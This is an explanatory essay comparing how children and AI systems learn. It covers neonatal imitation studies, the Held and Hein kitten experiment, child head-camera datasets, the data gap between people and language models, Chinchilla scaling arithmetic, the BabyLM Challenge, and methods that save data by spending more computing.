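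The two founders sounded less critical of human data than Sutton had a year earlier. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But Javed doesn't think their algorithms would work on an existing language model, because a network has to learn, as it acquires its knowledge, how fast each connection should change. Oak Lab's approach would therefore require training a new model from scratch, even on the same human text.

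## What do children learn by watching?

Sutton's case for learning from experience rests partly on a claim about animals. He told Patel that animals learn to predict and learn by trial and error, but that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation". Squirrels learn about the world without examples of correct behaviour. When Patel said that children watch people and try to say the same words, Sutton asked about the first six months of life. Patel thought that even then babies try to shape their mouths like their mothers', but Sutton sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes with no example to follow.

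Children are the best evidence that a learner can reach general intelligence. If they do so partly by copying, copying must matter more than Sutton suggests.

### Newborns and tongues

In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers. A baby can't see its own face, so the finding suggested an inborn link between seeing a movement and making it.

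Babies often stick out their tongues anyway, so an experiment on imitation has to show that they do it more after seeing a tongue than after seeing something else. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) used ten comparisons for each gesture, showing 106 infants a range of faces, hand gestures, sounds and moving objects at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Overall, the babies stuck out their tongues more when shown a tongue than when shown a pointing finger or a spoon poking out of a tube, but no more than when shown an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

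The choice of comparison could create the appearance of imitation. The researchers would have found significant imitation at one week and nine weeks if they had used only the open mouth as a comparison, but none at any age if they had used only the happy face. No gesture at any age showed significant imitation against all ten comparisons.

That is a strict test, and researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate. In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) claim that the same data contain evidence of tongue imitation. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) report that 42 babies, all no more than three days old, imitated tongue, head and finger movements.

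In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But most of the results cluster around zero, and some very large effects from particular institutions pull up the average. Earlier reviewers had blamed the disagreement between studies on differences in method, such as how long a baby had to respond, but none of the thirteen differences tested explained it. The researchers' institution did explain it, as six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation. Small studies with null results also seem to be missing from the literature. Davis and colleagues accept that the six groups may be doing something right that nobody has recorded. All seven researchers on the meta-analysis also worked on the 2016 study, so they have a side in the dispute too.

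Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation emerges at around six to eight months. If so, Sutton is right about the first six months, but not necessarily about what happens afterwards.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children do imitate. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole at the top, which did nothing to release the reward. The chimpanzees copied this step when the box was opaque. When the box was transparent and they could see that the stick achieved nothing, they mostly left the step out, but the children still copied it.

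Davis and colleagues describe a similar but more general difference. Children copy the actions themselves, while the other great apes tend to aim for the same result in their own way. This supports Sutton's view of animals but makes it harder to extend that view to people.

Copying even the useless steps can be sensible, because a learner often can't tell which ones they are. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that this is why many human skills depend on copying. Patel put Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting to Sutton. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders and perhaps adjust a few details.

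Henrich also points to lost explorers such as Sir John Franklin's crew, who died in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit families knew how to live. The case isn't a clean test, because even skilled hunters would have struggled to feed more than a hundred sailors, but the crew's intelligence and effort didn't make up for their lack of local knowledge.

Somebody still had to discover each step. Patel, relaying the argument, said a culture does this over many generations, in a process that may resemble reinforcement learning. Sutton agreed, but called copying "a small thing" on top of trial and error. Earlier in the interview, when Patel pointed out that no other animal can go to the moon, Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Nobody has built a machine that learns like a squirrel, so we don't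 know how much about human intelligence would be left to explain.

### Finding the movements

Even children who copy everything don't learn by behaviour cloning, because they don't receive the demonstrator's commands as a cloning program does. A child who watches someone tie a shoelace sees the fingers and the lace, but not the signals that move the fingers. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, which *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes as having to turn what one sees or hears into a matching movement of one's own.

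Sutton is therefore right that infants have no targets for their muscles, but he allowed that a baby may want to make the same sound as an adult, and that sound is a target. Songbirds learn this way. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song matches. If biologists deafen a bird after it hears the song but before it practises, it never learns to sing normally. The young bird uses the adult's song as a goal and finds the right movements by trial and error. So at least some animals imitate without anything like a school, although few species learn sounds this way.

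Children can also copy an action that they have only seen someone fail to do. In a 1995 experiment by Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail because a hand slipped off the end. The children then pulled it apart about as often as those who had seen the adult succeed, whereas a policy trained by behavioural cloning would have learned to copy the slip.

This seems to conflict with children copying useless steps. One explanation is that children assume an adult who does something deliberately has a reason, so they copy putting the stick in the hole but not the slip of the hand.

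Patel accepts that cultural learning isn't next-token prediction, but he says it isn't the pursuit of a well-defined reward either. He also points out that evolution produced an agent that learns from rewards and can choose when to imitate, while AI developers have reversed the order, with language models imitating first and learning from rewards later.

### A person on a screen

A person can teach a baby things that a film of the same person doesn't, which is evidence against the idea that children learn mainly from seeing what people do. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, Mandarin speakers read to nine-month-old American babies and played with them over twelve sessions. These babies could then tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish. Other babies watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers, and did no better than babies who had heard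 only English.

A recording can't respond to a child, which might explain the difference. *Let's Chat* tested this with children of 24 and 30 months. A speaker looked at an object hidden in a container and named it while another object was visible. Both age groups learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room. Neither group did better than chance with video, even when the person on the screen used the child's name and waited for the child to pay attention. But the 30-month-olds also learned from an unresponsive speaker in the room, so a lack of response can't fully explain the difference.

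The gap also appears when children copy movements. Zimmermann, Moser and colleagues (2015, *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?*) found that children aged 2 and 2.5 were significantly worse at copying how to assemble a three-piece puzzle after seeing it done on television than after seeing it done live.

*2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support* cites a meta-analysis of imitation studies in which children learned less from video than from a live person, by an average of 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, about 72% of children who learn from a live person do better than the average child who learns from video. In the paper's own study the gap was 0.74 standard deviations, even though the two-year-olds had their parents' help and saw each task on a tablet three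 times instead of the usual two.

*I'm Doing Better on My Own* points out that toddlers do still learn something from video. The gap also has more to do with toddlers than with video, because the film showed the puzzle going together and an adult could have copied it easily. Toddlers seem to have trouble applying what they see on a flat screen to real objects. A network trained on film doesn't have to switch from one kind of teacher to another, so toddlers' difficulty isn't evidence that film contains too little information.

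### The kitten in the basket

A film also differs from life in that the viewer's movements don't change what they see. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much this matters with ten pairs of kittens, which they raised mostly in the dark. For about three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, harnessed to a bar that carried the other kitten in a basket. The first kitten's movements also moved the second, so both saw roughly the same stripes.

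Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when a surface came near and avoided a steep drop. The kittens that had ridden in the basket generally didn't. They had seen the view change, but the changes didn't depend on their own steps. The experiment resembles the two-key game, in which recordings show both paths but not what the keys do.

These tests measured whether a kitten could use sight to guide its movements. They don't show that the carried kittens understood less of what they saw. Those kittens could also turn their heads, so they weren't completely passive, and they caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. Watching may have helped them learn faster, but to test that, the researchers would have needed to compare them with kittens that had seen nothing.

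### A camera on a child's head

A network trained on film from a child's head camera is in much the same position as the kitten in the basket. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes SAYCam, about 500 hours of such film from three children who wore the camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, this is about 1% of the child's waking time over that period.

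One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, $v$, and another turns the words somebody was saying at that moment into a list, $u$. Given $N$ frames and their $N$ utterances, training reduces

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}$$

for each frame $i$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the network separates good matches from bad ones. This is like a multiple-choice test in which the network has to pick the utterance that went with the frame. If someone says "ball" when a ball and a shoe are in view, and again when a ball and a dog are, only the ball fits both occasions. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

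In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) describe the 2024 network's performance as high on 22 categories from the child's own recordings and modest on 64 categories from elsewhere. They then trained separate networks on recordings from each of the three SAYCam children, and each network learned to match words with things. The choice of child seemed to matter more than the network's design.

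Lake told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. The experiment supports this for the names of common objects, which are a small part of what a language model learns.

Models can learn more than nouns from the recordings. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on one child's recordings without labels. The models could then learn to recognise kinds of action from a few labelled examples, and they represented objects more accurately than models trained on still images from the same recordings.

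### What more hours add

A newer collection, BabyView, is several times larger. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of it from 48 children, which together equal about seven months of one child's waking life. They tested networks on 60 common objects by giving them a word and four photographs to choose from, so guessing would score 25%.

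The best network scored 81.6%, but its visual part had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks whose visual part was trained only on the children's footage scored far lower, though still above chance when they had enough of it. They could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty was probably in linking words to objects in cluttered homes. More hours of footage helped both kinds of network, and it made little difference whether the hours came from a few children or many.

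Most of those hours added little. A commercial AI model classified only 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, and checks by people suggest the true figure is about 16%. Training on just that 10% raised the best network's score to 88.8%. Unlike the networks, a child who can follow a speaker's gaze has a way to pick out these moments.

Children's learning also follows a different curve from the networks'. By their first birthday, children have been awake for more hours than the whole collection contains, yet they recognise few of the test words. They then learn very quickly during their second year. The networks begin learning from much less data but improve more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children speed up because their memory, attention and social understanding are developing too, but didn't test this. On a harder vocabulary test for children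 aged 5 to 12, the best network scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never appeared in its training.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network without any help from internet images. They used 863 hours of BabyView and, separately, other collections with similar numbers of images and utterances. The tests covered nouns, adjectives and grammar, and included rare words. Guessing would score 50%.

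| Training data | Network that matches images to words | Network that writes captions |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, 75% of captions shuffled | 61.2% | 50.9% |

Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between what children see and what they hear. The last two rows support this, because shuffling captions lowers the scores. But even with most captions shuffled, the matching network learned far more from the photographs than from the children's film, so other differences, such as blur and short utterances, may also matter.

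Video that teaches few words can still teach a lot about space and objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct a video frame from a tenth of its patches and an earlier frame, taken less than half a second before. The earlier frame shows what everything looks like, so the network uses the patches mainly to work out what has moved. After training, the researchers can shift one patch of a cup in the input and see what moves with it in the predicted frame. Whatever moves with it is probably part of the cup.

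The network learned from 868 hours of BabyView video. It could tell from a pair of stereo images which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. Its performance at tracking points and outlining objects was competitive with that of several specialised programs trained on labelled examples. It also got nearly everything right in short tests of what happens when a hand moves an object, while a V-JEPA 2 model trained on the same video did worse. When trained on only 132 hours from a single child, the network did about as well on most tasks.

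Aw and colleagues wrote the procedures for shifting patches and interpreting the results, rather than having the network learn them. They compare these procedures to circuits that evolution may have built into the brain. The network works with only two frames at a time, so they didn't test whether it represents hidden objects as still existing. It also learned no words, and the obvious next experiment is to use it as the visual part of a word-learning network. If it worked as well as the version trained on internet images, a child's own film would be enough for a network to learn both to see and to name common objects.

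### What the camera leaves out

Successes in these experiments are more informative than failures. If a network learns the word "ball" from 61 hours of film, the film contains enough information to learn it, but a network that fails may have needed the other 99% of the child's experience or a better training method.

Video from a child's head camera records roughly what the child saw, but not the decisions that produced the view. When a toddler opens a box to see what is inside, the camera films the contents. A network trained on the video benefits from the child's curiosity, but it can't choose to open a different box, and it never receives the commands that moved the child's hand. The camera also points where the head points, which isn't always where the eyes are looking, and it doesn't record touch or taste.

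In other ways the network has an advantage. Frank and colleagues trained theirs on the same film 20 times, in random order. But repetition may not be essential for learning about objects. Aw and colleagues also trained a network on one child's film only once, and it did about as well. It saw the film in order of the child's age, apart from some shuffling within periods of up to a day.

Researchers could measure what choosing actions adds to learning by repeating the kitten experiment with three copies of one network. The first would steer a camera around a simulated home, and the second would receive the same video without controlling anything. The third would receive the video along with the first copy's commands, which would separate the value of knowing the actions from the value of choosing them.

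## How much more data do language models need than people, and why?

Children hear far fewer words than language models train on, and most still learn to talk, read and do a job. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates the difference. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel gives a ratio of about a million, which corresponds to 200 trillion tokens.

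### Counting the words

Other reasonable assumptions give very different ratios. The table counts three words for every four tokens of text.

| What the person takes in | What the model trains on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million words by 18 | 100 trillion tokens | 375,000 |
| 200 million words by 18 | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 56,000 |
| 100 million words by 13 | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 110,000 |
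| 100 million words by 13 | 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 10,000 |
| 100 billion tokens by 18, counting all the senses | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 150 |

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives the figures for a 13-year-old and for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. It describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but the figures differ by five. Four would be about right for Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, so the gap has grown as companies have found more text.

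The last row uses Patel's own estimate that sight, hearing and the other senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He doesn't think this sensory input should count, because blind people are no less intelligent, an argument whose strengths and weaknesses were discussed earlier. He adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figure, and signed conversation also counts as language input.

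These ratios don't measure how much the learner ends up knowing. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even a poor language model from 2024 has much broader knowledge than any individual. Some of those trillions of tokens covered tax law, Portuguese poetry and the rules of obscure board games, which most 18-year-olds have never studied. A fairer test would compare how much data a person and a model need to learn the same skill.

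### The price of one more skill

Patel makes this comparison too, and thinks models still do badly. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But he says a company that wants to add a skill to a pretrained model pays at least hundreds of experts to write worked examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. His evidence includes job advertisements from the data suppliers Mercor and Surge, one of them for people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

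The advertisements show what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to become competent, because a company that sells a product will pay a lot to raise its reliability from 90% to 99%. Models can also learn some things from very little data. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, as long as the manual stays in the text it is working from. Patel's argument is strongest for skills that a model has to keep and that nobody can write down in a few pages.

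Patel's best-known example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even if we add everything the teenager has seen in 16 years, Patel says, this is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at 30 miles an hour takes 6.7 million hours, or 70 times as long. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, which at the same speed takes 3,600 times as long as the teenager's waking hours. Only Tesla's mileage fits Patel's estimate.

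Neither mileage figure exactly measures the training data, since companies don't train on every mile they record, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The standard of driving also differs, because new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and a robotaxi company has to do better than both. The software also has to run on a computer in the car, which limits its size. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. If smaller models need more data, this limit explains some of the difference in mileage.

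### Would a bigger model need less?

Larger models learn more from each token, so people may need less data than language models simply because their brains are bigger. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, gives a formula for estimating how much size could help:

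$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly a model predicts text, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say. The researchers found the other constants by fitting the formula to over 400 training runs, which gave $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

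Training takes computation roughly in proportion to $N \times D$, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best compromise by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which gives

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At this point, the two removable parts of the loss add up to

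$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

If the model had unlimited parameters, $A/N^{\alpha}$ would be zero. It could then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, $D'$, for which $B/D'^{\beta}$ equals this whole sum. Therefore

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

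Making the model unlimited in size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives. This factor depends only on the two exponents, because $A$, $B$ and $E$ drop out. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit, and their corrected exponents give a factor of 7.1. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, propose a formula in which size and data interact. On their two main sets of training runs, the new formula's exponents give factors of 2.7 and 7.7, while the older formula fitted to the same runs gives 8.1 and 14.

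The saving can be larger for a model that is small relative to its training data. Companies often train such models because they are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, removing the limit on size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 55 using the original constants, and about 170 using Besiroglu's. Even with a factor of 170, the model would still need hundreds of times as many words as a person.

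But the formula may not hold for anything like a brain. The original runs used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens. A brain-sized network trained on a person's 200 million words would be thousands of times larger than any of those models and have 25 times less data than the smallest run. It would have about two millionths of a token for each parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Videau and colleagues also found that the older formula's errors were largest where model size and data were most out of balance. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* assumes that the model reads its data only once, whereas people reread and rehearse. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, either.

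Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, offer a more direct test, because they trained models on 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's person takes in. The models could read the text repeatedly and had strong protection against memorising it. The loss followed

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

with $N$ in billions. Their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, is already within 0.04 of the limit. If this trend continues, 100 trillion parameters would hardly help. It is an extrapolation from four models of one standard design, but it is bad news for the idea that size alone explains how people learn.

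The comparison with people also has a problem that better fits won't solve, because the formula could be right about how much data prediction requires and still be a poor guide to how much understanding requires. By the original formula, a brain-sized network that read 200 million tokens once would predict text about as well as a well-balanced model with 70 million parameters, trained on 1.7 billion tokens. That sounds much too pessimistic for anything that learns like a person. But according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people understand far more than it did.

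### What a player already knows

Adults who learn something new bring years of experience to it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) disguised familiar things in a game to measure how much this experience helps. Players had to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, but the researchers didn't tell them the goal. Each version looked different, but only the one with altered ladders worked differently. A new group of 120 players tried each version.

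| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures replaced the objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Background patterns hid the platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
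| The same, but with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| All the visual clues about objects disappeared | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did when the objects were shown as plain blocks. Knowing that a key opens a door helped players, but more general knowledge helped them more, such as knowing that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, and some said the only way to win was to memorise the route.

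Earlier experience therefore made people about 11 times faster in this game. Dubey and colleagues also tested people and a reinforcement learning program on a simpler game, which lets us compare this effect with the gap between people and machines. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the simpler game, or 6,500 when the objects had unfamiliar textures. The program needed about 4 million either way. The unfamiliar textures thus reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If people had slowed down 11-fold, as they did in the larger game, their advantage would still have been about 120-fold.

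Experience also explains part of that remainder, because even in the hardest version, players knew that objects fall and that the left key moves the character left. The program dates from 2017, and newer ones learn faster. EfficientZero V2, described earlier, gets only 100,000 decisions in each Atari game, although those are different games. The experiment supports the view that it is unfair to compare an experienced person with an untrained network, but it doesn't show that experience explains the whole difference.

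Prior experience also does less to explain why language models need more data than people, because the models have already had an enormous amount of experience before anyone teaches them a particular skill. It can explain why an adult learns a new game quickly, but not how a child gains such experience from so little language, unless much of it comes through the other senses.

### What evolution could have supplied

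Perhaps a child starts with knowledge that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, and pretraining only makes up for a model's lack of it. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. Frontier models take up terabytes, while he puts the genome at 3 gigabytes. The correct figure is 0.75 gigabytes, because each of the genome's 3 billion letters has four possible values, or two bits. That is one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

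This rules out a genome that lists the strength of each connection, but knowledge could still be inborn, because a short set of rules can produce a large and useful structure. A newborn foal can walk within hours, and its genome is similar in size to ours. The genome could also specify how connections change with experience, when each part of the brain develops, and what an animal finds rewarding.

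Patel favours an explanation of this kind. He likens what evolution did to choosing good settings and training objectives, after which each brain still has to learn its connections during life. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the objectives were evolution's more important discovery. For example, an infant with an inborn interest in faces and voices would attend to the most informative parts of its surroundings without having to learn which parts those are.

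Curiosity is an inborn drive that is fairly easy to imitate. The program in Dubey's experiment earned points for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. Simpler programs without this reward were too slow to finish the game. Even with it, Dubey's program needed 4 million key presses. So curiosity helps, but this version of it accounts for little of the difference between the program and people.

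Children's choices about what to learn may not be especially clever either. A learner who always picks the most informative example could in theory need far less data than one who takes examples as they come. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that children watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. But a toddler may notice something different on each viewing, so the repetition could be less wasteful than it looks.

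Evolution also can't explain why models need so much data to learn new skills after pretraining. Patel points out that even if trillions of tokens only give a model what a newborn inherits, it should need little data to learn from then on.

### The same data for both

In an online debate in 2026, one side argued that most of the data gap between language models and people disappears when the comparisons are fair. It said people look efficient because they bring prior experience, learn from more than text, use much larger networks and practise in their imagination, and that AI companies had little reason to save data while text was plentiful. It expected familiar methods, including world models and better use of each example, to close the rest of the gap, although most of these would need more computing.

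Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied that a fair comparison still favours the brain. In his comparison, a learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a car. If any known algorithm could learn to drive this way, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He doesn't accept that the only obstacles are the cost of training such a system and the size of the computer it would need.

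His opponent gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. He also conceded that some ideas are missing, particularly about how to learn a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations. So both accept that current methods don't learn as people do from the same amount of data. They disagree about how much has to change, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question.

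Narrower experiments have given people and networks equal data. Orhan (2022), in *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*, gave networks a classic memory test in which people see 2,500 pictures once each, for three seconds. They are then shown pairs of pictures and say which one they saw before. Networks already trained on other images needed about ten exposures to do as well as people did after one, and untrained networks needed dozens.

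After a single exposure, Orhan's main model got 53.2% right and one a quarter of the size got 51.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Orhan calculates that a model would need about $10^{19}$ parameters to match people if every fourfold increase in size added two percentage points, and about $10^{13}$ if it added four. The measured difference between the two models is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so these estimates are weak evidence of how much increasing size could help. The networks were small and were given the pictures at a much lower resolution than people were.

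Other comparisons are more favourable to machines. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that large language models routinely memorise whole pages after training on them once, which hardly any person can do. It also lists several cases where networks learn about as well as brains from little data, including research that compared the vision of chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These results suggest that a 100,000-fold gap in word count doesn't mean networks extract 100,000 times less from each example. They don't answer Byrnes, who is asking for one algorithm that learns everything a person does.

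### Learning English from a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has limited models' training text to roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two aims as finding methods that could make large models cheaper to train and producing models whose behaviour is more likely to tell us something about people. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates the smaller amount with what children hear in their first two to five years and the larger with what they hear by the age of about 12. In 2026 the organisers added a track with Dutch and Chinese as well as English (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

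The limits are looser than they sound. Models may go through the text ten times, so a model in the smaller track can process 100 million words in total. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the number of words processed from the amount of text. Someone who reads a thousand-word article ten times, for example, has read ten thousand words but only one article. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that the challenge doesn't limit computing, so an entry can use fewer words by doing more calculation with each one.

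A central test is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, for instance "the dogs by the gate bark" over "the dogs by the gate barks". The organisers of the first challenge reported that the winning models had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners used a design called LTG-BERT, which Wilcox (2025) recommends as a starting point for small-scale language modelling. LTG-BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides.

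This is strong evidence that a network can learn much of English grammar from the number of words a child gets. It is much weaker evidence about the other things people learn from language, because the tests are short and the models can't hold a conversation or explain a contract. The training text also includes Wikipedia, so it differs from the language young children hear.

Some attempts to make models learn more like children have worked better than others. Arranging the text from easy to hard was popular in the first challenge but brought little improvement. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* reports that giving a model a fading memory for recent words improved its language learning but made it worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. A more human-like mechanism therefore doesn't necessarily make a model resemble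 people in other ways.

### Paying with computing instead of data

The simplest way to save data is to reuse it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that, with the same amount of computing, training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on the same total amount of new text. Further repeats help less, and a company with plenty of new text gains nothing from repeating it.

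When Kim and colleagues trained ordinary models on 200 million tokens, too many passes over the data made the models worse at predicting new text, because they began to memorise the training text. Making the models larger eventually had the same effect. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, a single large model did as well as an ordinary one would with 2.09 times as much data.

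Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped more. Averaging five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as using 3.75 times as much data. The researchers estimate that unlimited models of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times. They got similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue beyond that, though they call their projections noisy.

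These savings take a lot of computing. Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would pair 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million parameters, trained in a single pass. Training the five large models for 16 passes each, as the paper's rule of thumb suggests, takes about 11,000 times as much computing. Running five models also takes a lot of computing, but this can be avoided. The researchers had eight smaller models generate text, trained one model of the same size on a mixture of this and the original text, and kept 83% of the benefit.

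Their most impressive result is in mathematics, where eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6% on average across three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving came from better settings, since changing how many examples the model processed at a time raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. All the models started from a version of Llama that had already completed ordinary pretraining, so the saving applies only to the last stage of training.

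A model can also generate more of its own training data. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) finds pairs of related documents in a collection and trains a model to write one from the other. To do this well, the model has to identify what the two documents have in common and express it in another way. It then writes new documents, which are added to the original training data. In tests on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Every final model was trained on the same number of tokens, but finding the pairs and writing the new documents took extra computing.

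*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a rare method that can save both data and computing. Before a model sees any language, it learns to predict how patterns on a grid change. Each sequence follows a different hidden rule, which the model must infer from what it has seen so far. After about 160 million tokens of such patterns, models reached a given level on ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than models without this preparation. The patterns also worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much web text. The gain is modest, but it has some bearing on the argument about evolution, because the program that generates the patterns is tiny, so a few rules can give a network a useful start without storing any of its weights.

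Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when data is scarce, but doubts that we can learn much about people from repetition and replay. Someone who replays a memory usually pays little attention to anything else, so the replay takes the place of new experience, whereas a computer can process the same page thousands of times without missing anything. By his reasoning, a fair count of the machine's data would include every pass, which would remove much of the saving from repeated data.

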